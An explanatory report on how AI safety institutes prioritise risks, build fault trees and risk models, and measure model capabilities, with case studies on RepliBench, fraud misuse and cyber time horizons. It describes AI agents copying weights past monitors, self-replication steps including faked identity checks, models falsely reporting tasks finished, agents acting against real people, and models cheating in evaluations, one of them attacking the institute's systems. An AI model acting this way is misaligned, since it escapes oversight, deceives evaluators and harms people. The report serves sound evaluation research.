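Some evidence never reaches a newspaper or a public database. UK AISI develops its accounts of AI-assisted crime with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security partners. It works on cyber risks with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and it also partners with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. These partners may know about cases still under investigation or the methods of foreign hackers, and intelligence services sometimes learn of a plan before anyone carries it out.

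The police usually hear about a crime after it happens, and only if the victim reports it. Even then, the officer who takes a fraud report may be unable to tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. AISI said it planned to work with developers and law enforcement to study the prompts criminals actually use. This could give earlier warning, since people often ask a model for help before they commit a crime. It would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

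AI-generated child sexual abuse material is an example of a concern that became a higher priority. In May 2025, UK AISI described it as an emerging area it was exploring. AISI records that by 17 December it had published an approach to tackling the material with government and expert partners. Seven months is quick for a government body, though such material had been reported before May.

### From signals to priorities

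Scanning produces many more signals than an institute can follow up. The institute can shorten the list by asking a group of experts. For example, an OECD expert group identified 38 possible risks from AI through research, discussion and a survey of its members, and then worked on a report that would narrow them to the ten most important (OECD, 2024). Asking experts is quick and draws on many kinds of expertise. But if they do not record their reasons, nobody knows what new evidence should change the ranking.

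UK AISI has published three factors that it uses to set priorities:

- **Severity:** whether the risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security.
- **Dependence on advanced AI:** whether the most capable models make the risk much worse.
- **Fit:** whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver a solution.

The AISI agenda does not weight these factors. It also omits likelihood, so a terrible but very improbable event could rank high. The institute's societal resilience team uses more practical criteria. AISI says the team looks for serious harms from current or near-term AI that it can feasibly track and reduce. This keeps the work realistic but favours risks that are easy to measure.

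The following example compares fraud by cloned voice with a bank run in which many AI agents withdraw their users' money at the same time. The scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), are invented for illustration.

| Candidate risk | Severity | Dependence on advanced AI | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run by AI agents | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Fraud by cloned voice | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Voice fraud scores high on severity because it is already happening and could reach almost anyone. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. Voice fraud scores low on dependence because criminals can commit it with cheap, widely available tools. A run on a bank by AI agents would require models that can act with little supervision, and a central bank would have to do much of the work on that risk.

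The 4 for the severity of the bank run is doubtful because it assumes that agents will control enough money to put a bank in trouble. Stein counted 1,578 servers that can make payments but did not measure how much money passes through them, and calls structural risks of this kind mostly theoretical so far. If agents handle only a small share of all payments, a 2 would be more reasonable. The total would then drop to 9, and voice fraud would rank first.

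The institute should therefore try to learn how much money agents move before it debates the other scores. Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, and a central bank is well placed to ask payment companies for that figure. The institute can start a risk model for whichever danger ranks highest and review the ranking when the figure changes.

Adding the scores is also a choice. An institute that gave fit twice the weight would have had a tie at 14 from the start.

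### How scanning goes wrong

People tend to find the dangers they already worry about. The British Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for an earlier set of scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, and deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of the experts thought policy intervention would be necessary. This is defensible in a planning exercise, but a minister who took the scenarios as a fair sample of likely futures would be too pessimistic.

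The small size of the field makes this worse. UK AISI supplied most of the *International AI Safety Report*'s secretariat and also worked on GO-Science's newer government scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. Stein informally reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stephen Casper, one of the report's writers, reviewed Stein's study. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though none of this is improper. A priority list that only gains items is a warning sign, as is a round of interviews in which everyone agrees. Talking to sceptics, or to people such as teachers and bank fraud staff who see AI from another side, would help.

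Press-driven alarms are easier to spot. One dramatic case leads to dozens of articles, the count in a news-based database goes up, and a minister asks what the institute is doing about it. If most of the reports trace back to the same event, or a risk moves up the ranking without new evidence of its severity, press coverage is probably driving the concern. Striking statistics can have the same effect. One study estimated that 96 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic, but that figure doesn't measure how many people the videos hurt.

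The hardest problem is that some evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is strong or weak. UK AISI's agenda gives no details of its work on dual-use science, meaning research that could also help someone make a weapon, and the institute says it cannot publish all its methods. It has good reason, since a weapon-maker could use an account of exactly where AI helps. The White House's testing framework is also unpublished. Outsiders should be most doubtful when officials call a risk high without giving a date, a method or a level of confidence, and repeat the same words a year later although the models have changed. An institute could reduce the problem by having a second team with security clearance, perhaps in an allied country, review the raw evidence separately. It could then publish whether the two teams agreed without revealing what either saw.

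## Turning a concern into something that can be tested

Once an institute has picked a danger to study, it needs a question that a test can answer. "AI could help criminals attack hospitals" is too vague to test because it leaves open who the criminals are, what they would do and how much the AI would contribute. The staff fill in these details with a risk model.

Suppose they start from this scenario: someone with no hacking experience uses an AI agent to lock a hospital's patient records, then demands a ransom. The actor is an amateur with an ordinary subscription and a few weeks to spare. This detail matters because an amateur may give up when a model refuses to help, while a professional may know how to get round the refusal. AISI tries to work out how much expertise a person would need to draw each dangerous ability out of a model. The staff then list the steps of the attack, the ability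 that each step requires and a task to measure it:

| Step | Ability the agent needs | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | Find a weakness that the hospital has not fixed | Break into a practice server with a known fault |
| Reach the records | Move from one computer to another | Get from a reception computer to the records server in a simulated network |
| Disable the backups | Recognise and switch off backup systems | Find them in the simulated network and delete a marked file |

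The plan also needs a result that would change somebody's decision. For example, a developer might agree to limit the agent's hacking abilities to vetted customers if the agent completes all three tasks with instructions an amateur could write.

The French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. Its paper *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, which AISI summarises, then advises starting with light tests and going deeper only if those show a signal. In the hospital example, a month's work on a full simulated network is probably not justified if the agent cannot break into the practice server. If the developer would release the model whatever the score, the institute should spend its time on something else or find a different decision-maker.

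This advice takes little effort to follow and helps institutes avoid testing things merely because they are easy to test. It works less well for emerging risks, because an institute may need to measure an ability for a year before anyone has a decision to make about it. The decision can then be a small one, such as whether to build a harder test.

A test can also reveal too little to justify the time and resources it takes. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a notice from an AI security company about a paper its chief executive co-wrote, describes a three-step check for deciding whether regulators should require a particular evaluation. Among other things, the evaluation must provide meaningful information about the risk, and the check includes weighing the evaluation against burdens such as computing and release delays.

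The Network's joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), also requires evaluators to define exactly what a test measures and what it leaves out. If an ability has several parts, evaluators should measure them separately or make sure one does not distort the score for another. For example, an agent might break into the practice server but still fail the test because it wrote its answer in the wrong format. NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score. A computer can easily check whether an agent deleted a file, but not whether its ransom demand would frighten a hospital manager into paying.

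A score on a dangerous ability means little without a risk model, but not every evaluation needs one. According to AISI, when members of the Network met AI companies, some people pointed out that some evaluations don't measure risk, such as those that compare models on public benchmarks.

### Fault trees

UK AISI maps the ways people could lose control of an AI system by adapting two methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In one of these, fault tree analysis, engineers start with the accident they want to prevent and work backwards through its possible causes. At each branch, they ask whether the event above requires all the causes below it or any one is enough.

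If they can estimate a probability for each cause, they can combine them with two rules:

- **All needed:** P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- **Any suffices:** P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The second rule works out the chance that every cause fails to occur and subtracts it from one.

Here is the hospital example again, with invented numbers. The attacker can get in through a fake email to staff, which works with probability 0.3, or through outdated software, which works with probability 0.2. Either is enough, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. The attacker then has a 0.5 chance of reaching the records and a 0.2 chance of disabling the backups. The attack requires all three steps, so its chance of success is 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.044, or about 4 per cent.

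Both rules assume that the causes are independent, so that the success of one step tells you nothing about the next. Hospitals are unlikely to work like that. One that neglects its software probably neglects its backups as well. Suppose half of all hospitals are careless and half are careful:

| | Careless hospital | Careful hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Reach the records | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
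| Disable the backups | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.237 | 0.0004 | 0.119 |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the chance of a successful attack on a randomly chosen hospital is now about 12 per cent, nearly three times the first answer. When any one cause is enough, the estimate is too high instead. If the outdated software only lets attackers into hospitals where the email would have worked anyway, the chance of getting in is 0.3, not 0.44.

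AI makes this problem worse because the same model helps with every step. If a new model doubled the original chance of success at each of the three steps, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise eightfold, from about 4 to 35 per cent. An institute that looked at each step separately could easily underestimate this increase.

The probabilities are also much less reliable than those for a power station. Engineers can count how often a type of valve has failed, but institutes have few AI-assisted attacks to count, and attackers, unlike valves, look for the weakest point in the system. The structure of the tree is therefore usually more useful than the overall probability at the top, because staff can use it to see which steps an attacker cannot do without, and so which abilities to test first.

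### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Some accidents happen although every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find these as well as ordinary failures. The method treats safety as a matter of control, and asks how each instruction in a system could cause harm. It has four steps, shown here for an AI company that wants to stop its own coding agent from copying a model to an outside server:

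1. **Name the loss and the dangerous situation that could lead to it.** The company loses control of the model. The dangerous situation is that the agent can send large files out of the network.
2. **Draw who controls what.** An engineer can stop the agent, and a monitoring program sends the engineer alerts about it. The drawing includes both the commands and the information that comes back.
3. **Ask how each command could be unsafe.** The engineer might not give the stop command, might give it at a time when stopping does damage, might give it too late, or might lift it too soon.
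4. **Look for the reasons.** The engineer might stop the agent too late because the alerts arrive overnight and nobody reads them until morning.

In this example, the monitor correctly flags the transfer, the engineer follows the normal routine, and the agent still finishes copying the model by dawn. A fault tree that includes only broken parts would miss this. But STPA does not produce a probability, and its results depend on how well the drawing matches what people really do at work.

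After this mapping, AISI checks for gaps in the controls by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It then looks for future AI abilities that would make a control useless and builds tests for them. In the example, AISI might test whether the agent can disguise a transfer so that the monitor does not flag it.

### From one ability to many

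"Escaping human control" is too broad an ability to measure with a single test. AISI breaks such abilities into smaller ones with a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from a broad ability to the narrower ones it depends on and never form a loop. Staff keep dividing until they reach abilities they can measure with a task.

Unlike a simple tree, the graph lets two branches share an ability. For instance, an agent that can rent a server could use the server to run a copy of itself or to keep a spare copy in case somebody deletes the first. The institute has to test this ability only once. The two branches are also not independent, since an improvement in renting servers would help with both.

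Testing the parts of a task separately can give earlier warning than testing the whole task, because a model may fail at the whole for a year while steadily improving at most of the parts. To test the parts, the institute often builds mock websites and computer networks where an agent can try to open an account or move a file without affecting a real company.

### RepliBench

UK AISI used this approach in spring 2025 to study autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that spread across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* uses a modified fault tree to identify four abilities an agent would need: obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and continuing to run there without people regaining control.

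The benchmark has 20 evaluations, with 65 tasks according to the text and 86 according to a diagram in the same post. In one evaluation, the agent signs up for a cloud computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must copy itself across a network, and the copy must then do the same. In a third, the agent must produce a selfie and a matching fake identity card that would get past a bank's "know your customer" check.

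AISI tested seven frontier models. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest versions. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. All failed the identity check, often because they tried to draw the ID card with simple graphics code. They also struggled to steal weights behind realistic defences and to set up copies that kept running.

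Models sometimes failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. They reported finishing tasks they had not started, skipped steps that seemed unethical, or detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, recorded that by that summer two frontier models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while the best model of early 2023 had managed less than 5 per cent. The models were still weakest at the later stages, installing themselves on new machines and staying there. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores should not reassure anyone about the agents of late 2026.

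The benchmark's design makes an agent's failure more informative than its success. If the risk model is right, an agent that cannot do something replication requires probably cannot replicate. But an agent that passes every test may still fail in the real world, where it would have to do everything in sequence, undetected, and against harder defences than those in the tests.

### Fraud and cybercrime

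In its early tests of criminal misuse, UK AISI asked a model a single question, such as how to embezzle money without the auditors noticing, and recorded whether the model gave substantial help. A real fraudster would ask follow-up questions and might never mention a crime. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses longer conversations built around a risk model.

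They first looked at what new models could do that might help a criminal, such as searching the web or planning over many steps. From UK fraud law and past cases, they then identified six stages at which a criminal might want information: planning, researching the target, faking an identity, contacting and deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and reaching more victims. With advice from police and policy experts, they chose three common crimes:

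- **Romance scams:** the criminal builds a false relationship online and asks for money.
- **Impersonation of a chief executive:** the criminal tricks an employee into sending funds or sensitive information.
- **Identity theft:** the criminal obtains and uses someone's personal data.

Each crime had three versions, for an amateur, a technically skilled individual and an organised group. Each version had two prompts per stage, one with an openly criminal purpose and one with an innocent purpose, such as research for a security talk. This made 216 prompts. The researchers gave them to 14 models, including two that other people had "uncensored" by training away their safeguards. A language model graded every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales that the researchers had developed with experts. One scale measured whether a criminal could use the answer directly, and the other measured whether it offered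 more than a web search would.

Most answers were of little use. On the first scale, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, which meant a refusal or generic information. On the second, 67.5 per cent did no better than a basic search. Innocent wording raised the scores by about one point on average. Wording mattered most for identity theft, where the models refused nearly all the openly criminal requests. Simple "jailbreak" instructions, meant to switch off a model's safeguards, made almost no difference, and neither did the type of criminal.

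AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* found ready-to-use material in about 6 per cent of answers overall and 22.5 per cent of answers from the uncensored models. It concludes that high scores came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards, but the figures in the full study do not support so strong a claim. If all 14 models answered equal numbers of prompts, the two uncensored ones produced a little over half of the ready-to-use answers and only about a fifth of the most informative ones. Mistral Medium, which nobody had uncensored, had the highest average score for information when prompts were worded innocently. Safeguards clearly matter, but users can also get help without removing them.

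The results give developers a reason to look for criminal intent across a whole conversation instead of in one message, and give police a reason to watch uncensored models. They are weaker evidence about uplift, meaning how much better criminals do with AI than without it. Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find instead of comparing the answers with real searches. They also tested only text, on models from 2025 or earlier, without the methods that a determined attacker would use.

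### When the harm takes another route

A risk model makes testing manageable by focusing it on bottlenecks, the steps that seem hardest to do without. Its main weakness is that a criminal or an AI agent may find a way round them. In a fault tree, such a route is a missing branch. Suppose the hospital attacker could also reach the records through a software supplier, with a 10 per cent chance of success. If that route is independent of the first, the total chance rises from about 4 to 14 per cent. More careful tests of the original three steps would not reveal the missing route.

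A possible example in RepliBench is the identity check, which looked like a serious obstacle because it blocked access to ordinary banks. But the same models could already handle cryptocurrency, which may let an agent pay for some services without a bank account. An agent may not need to steal the weights either. If it uses a model through a paid online service, it could copy only the program that runs the agent and let the copy call the same service.

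The fraud study has a similar gap, since a criminal who gets poor advice from a text model can still use a cloned voice. A model can also cause harm by making existing crimes cheaper. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that tests of technical ability miss such practical factors. A model that writes only mediocre scam messages might still do great damage if it lets one person run a thousand scams at once.

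Expert review can expose some of these routes, especially if the experts did not help to write the risk model. UK AISI pairs cyber specialists with AI specialists and lets them work freely with an AI model instead of following fixed tasks. AISI says this gives a better picture of what a sophisticated attacker could do. It is useful to ask such a team to assume that the bottleneck will hold and look for another way to cause the harm. If they find one, the institute has to add a branch to its risk model and a test to its plan.

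Experts can still overlook a route to harm that nobody has seen used, and an incident may be the first sign of it. In summer 2026, AISI reported that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. No criminal was involved, so a risk model that started with a criminal giving instructions would not have covered this incident.

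## Testing models and tracking how fast abilities grow

Once staff know which abilities to measure, they choose between quick, cheap tests for comparing many models and slower ones for learning what a model could do in more realistic conditions.

| Kind of test | How it works | When institutes choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | The model answers questions or solves short puzzles, and a program or another model grades it | For a first look, or to compare many models over time |
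| Probing by experts | Specialists try whatever they think might work | When nobody can list the dangerous requests in advance, or to attack a model's safeguards |
| Simulated networks | An agent attacks a mock company network | When the harm requires many steps in sequence |
| Uplift studies | People attempt a task with AI or without it | To find out how much AI helps a person |

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of AISI's tests on more than 30 systems, has examples from most of these rows. To test scientific knowledge, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than the biologists in relative terms, which means a score of about 61 per cent.

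A model that answers questions well may still be unable to plan an experiment, so AISI also asks models to write complete laboratory protocols. A language model grades each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. AISI checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory to make sure that those with good grades worked.

Expert probing is harder to repeat than a fixed set of tasks because it depends on who the experts are, but it can measure things that fixed tasks miss. AISI's experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, so every system would have failed a pass-or-fail test. But AISI also recorded how much work each attack took, and found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart.

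The best-known simulated network is a UK AISI "cyber range" called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers count how many steps an agent completes, so they can see progress long before any agent finishes. When an agent stops, they can't always tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

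### Uplift studies

All these tests measure what a model does. To measure what a person can do with its help, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model, and the other usually has only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled.

In one such study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

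Here is how such a figure comes about, with invented numbers. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed with the internet alone and 25 of 50 succeed with AI. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, so they are 10/40 = 0.25 in the first group and 25/25 = 1 in the second. The odds ratio is 4. Statisticians work out its uncertainty on a logarithmic scale:

- **Standard error:** √(1/10 + 1/40 + 1/25 + 1/25) = 0.453
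- **95 per cent interval:** exp(ln 4 ± 1.96 × 0.453) = 1.6 to 9.7

The study would show that AI helps, but not whether it helps a little or a lot. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 2.6–6.2. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, which is one reason institutes run few uplift studies.

An odds ratio also says little by itself about how many people succeed. A ratio of 4.7 raises a success rate of 10 per cent to 34 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 82 per cent. Anyone deciding what to do about the risk needs the original rate as well. And a feasible protocol is only a plan, which an amateur might still fail to carry out in a laboratory. (NIST has a draft on uplift studies out for comment until February 2027.)

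### Getting a model's best performance

A model can do badly in a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers used it badly. To rule out the second explanation, testers try better prompts, give the model tools, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use those tools and break a task into parts. This work is called elicitation. According to AISI, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 per cent. A few lines of instructions can also affect a score. The US centre found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, recommends.

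The computing budget has proved especially important. Testers usually stop an agent once it has used a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, reported in spring 2026 that low limits understated what recent models could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* followed a few months later with results from other fields. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. Agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve around 8 per cent of the institute's own cyber tasks, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

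Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap affects the hardest tasks first. The exact rate at which the need grows is unclear because AISI's figures do not quite agree. The institute reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean that a task 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. But its examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, suggest a factor nearer 1,000.

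Extra computing does not help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. On the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. According to AISI, more computing helps when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, but does little when the agent gets no useful feedback.

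The risk model offers some guidance on how large a test's token budget should be, because it specifies the attacker. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Even an amateur could afford that, so a test capped at 2.5 million tokens assumes an attacker who spends unusually little.

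Large token budgets are expensive for an institute that has to run hundreds of tasks on every new model. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that, with the right statistical fit, 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. However, the short runs were poor at predicting which new tasks a new model would solve. An institute could use them for screening, but would still have to pay for the long runs if it was worried about a particular ability.

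### How sure can testers be?

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The difference could easily be luck, because with so few attempts a standard 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from 31 to 83 per cent for Mythos Preview and from 11 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.5.

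The calculation becomes harder when a test has several tasks and several attempts at each. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, and a model attempts each of them ten times. It always solves ten of the tasks and never solves the other ten. Its score is 50 per cent, but the uncertainty depends on what the testers want to know:

| Assumption | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| Only these 20 tasks matter | Close to zero width |
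| All 200 attempts are independent | 43 to 57 per cent |
| The 20 tasks are a sample of many similar ones | 28 to 72 per cent |

The middle row is wrong here because it comes from putting all 200 attempts into the usual formula, which treats ten attempts at one task as if they were attempts at ten different tasks. The last row is right for most policy questions, because those questions are about more than the 20 practice puzzles.

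This supports the advice in NIST's AI 800-3, which argues that results are statistically sounder if evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing them. Once evaluators state their model, readers can see which row of the table a margin of error belongs to and can object to the choice of model. AISI has released HiBayES, a tool for models that account for how attempts are grouped within tasks and tasks within subjects. Another AISI tool, optstop, continues tests where uncertainty is high and stops those whose results are already precise.

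Stated margins of error still miss some kinds of error. In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, the US centre gave the model a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on real software flaws, with a margin of 0.9 points. In a joint British and American assessment later that month, the model scored 24 per cent on the same test. The margin did not cover this 2.6-point difference, whatever its cause.

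### Time horizons and doubling times

Scores on benchmarks of different difficulty cannot be compared, so they are a poor record of progress. Many evaluators therefore use a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks were similar to those in the institute's collection.

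To get this figure, AISI first works out how long each task takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80 per cent.

With two horizons from different dates, anyone can work out how long it takes for the horizon to double:

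**doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(new horizon / old horizon)**

If the best model has a horizon of 15 minutes and the best model 15 months later has a horizon of two hours, the horizon has grown eightfold. That is three doublings in 15 months, so the doubling time is five months. If the later horizon were really one hour, the doubling time would be 7.5 months, and if it were four hours, 3.75 months. Because one bad estimate can shift the answer this much, AISI fits a curve through the leading models of each period instead of relying on two points.

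The public British series starts with the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. AISI found that the horizon for cyber tasks, at a 50 per cent success rate, had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called that an upper bound. Models also went from succeeding at hour-long software tasks less than 5 per cent of the time in late 2023 to more than 40 per cent by mid-2025.

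In May 2026 AISI published an estimate, made internally in February, that the cyber horizon at 80 per cent success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier estimated rate. Some of the difference may come from starting the curve later, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had just appeared. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. Results for software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. They support AISI's estimate but are not fully independent evidence, because AISI adapted METR's method and used a similar selection of models.

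The estimate was already out of date when AISI published it, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both done far better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The work on computing budgets then showed that the measured growth rate depends on how many tokens a model may use per task. The horizon at the frontier was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so the growth curve for the past year's models was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget. If the same held for the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9. A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget.

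A model can have a longer time horizon than its predecessor and still do worse on some tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task collection. For an institute with a risk model, performance on the step that blocks an attacker may matter more than average performance.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* paired each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison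 because it has only a few such networks.

The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The current gap may be slightly smaller than estimated, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from the open models. Defenders can use the gap to estimate roughly how long they have to fix weaknesses that closed models can already find before open models can find them too.

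The US centre (CAISI in its reports up to September 2026) uses a more elaborate method. It borrows item response theory from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In the centre's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI converts the results into points, with every extra 400 points multiplying a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high, so on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

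| Model | Published (2026) | Main finding of the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | Overall ability similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | July | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, six months older; cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6, four months older |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, far below the best closed models |
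| GLM-5.3 | September | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The DeepSeek assessment is a good argument for secret test questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about level with American models released two months earlier. The US centre chose its own benchmarks in advance, including some that are not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the DeepSeek model scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, the DeepSeek model scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or deliberately, and a developer can also choose which results to publish.

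In the British tests, the same DeepSeek model was five months behind on short cyber tasks, while the American figure of eight months covers five subjects. Both figures can be right, so it makes sense to name the subject whenever quoting a gap.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks on ten real software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. A test made up only of openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

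UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. In their tests, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the most serious level, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models reached that level on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its overall cyber score has an unusually wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the model's hosting set-up.

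GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites the US centre's verdict and adds the team's own tests. These showed that the model can build complete attacks on software unaided, as Mythos Preview can, and that simple techniques got round its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large advance. Japan's institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers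 say* (2026).

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed frontier are less consistent. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index of cyber ability to place GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview suggests a gap of only about four months, at least for building attacks. It is safer for defenders to assume the shorter gap.

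### What spoils a result

An agent can get the right answer by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that this had happened in all the institute's capability evaluations. AISI counts as cheating any shortcut that is outside the task or forbidden by the rules, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. All five models in its detailed analysis of cyber puzzles tried to cheat. CyberScoop lists them as GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. One model, given a puzzle that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on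 an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert.

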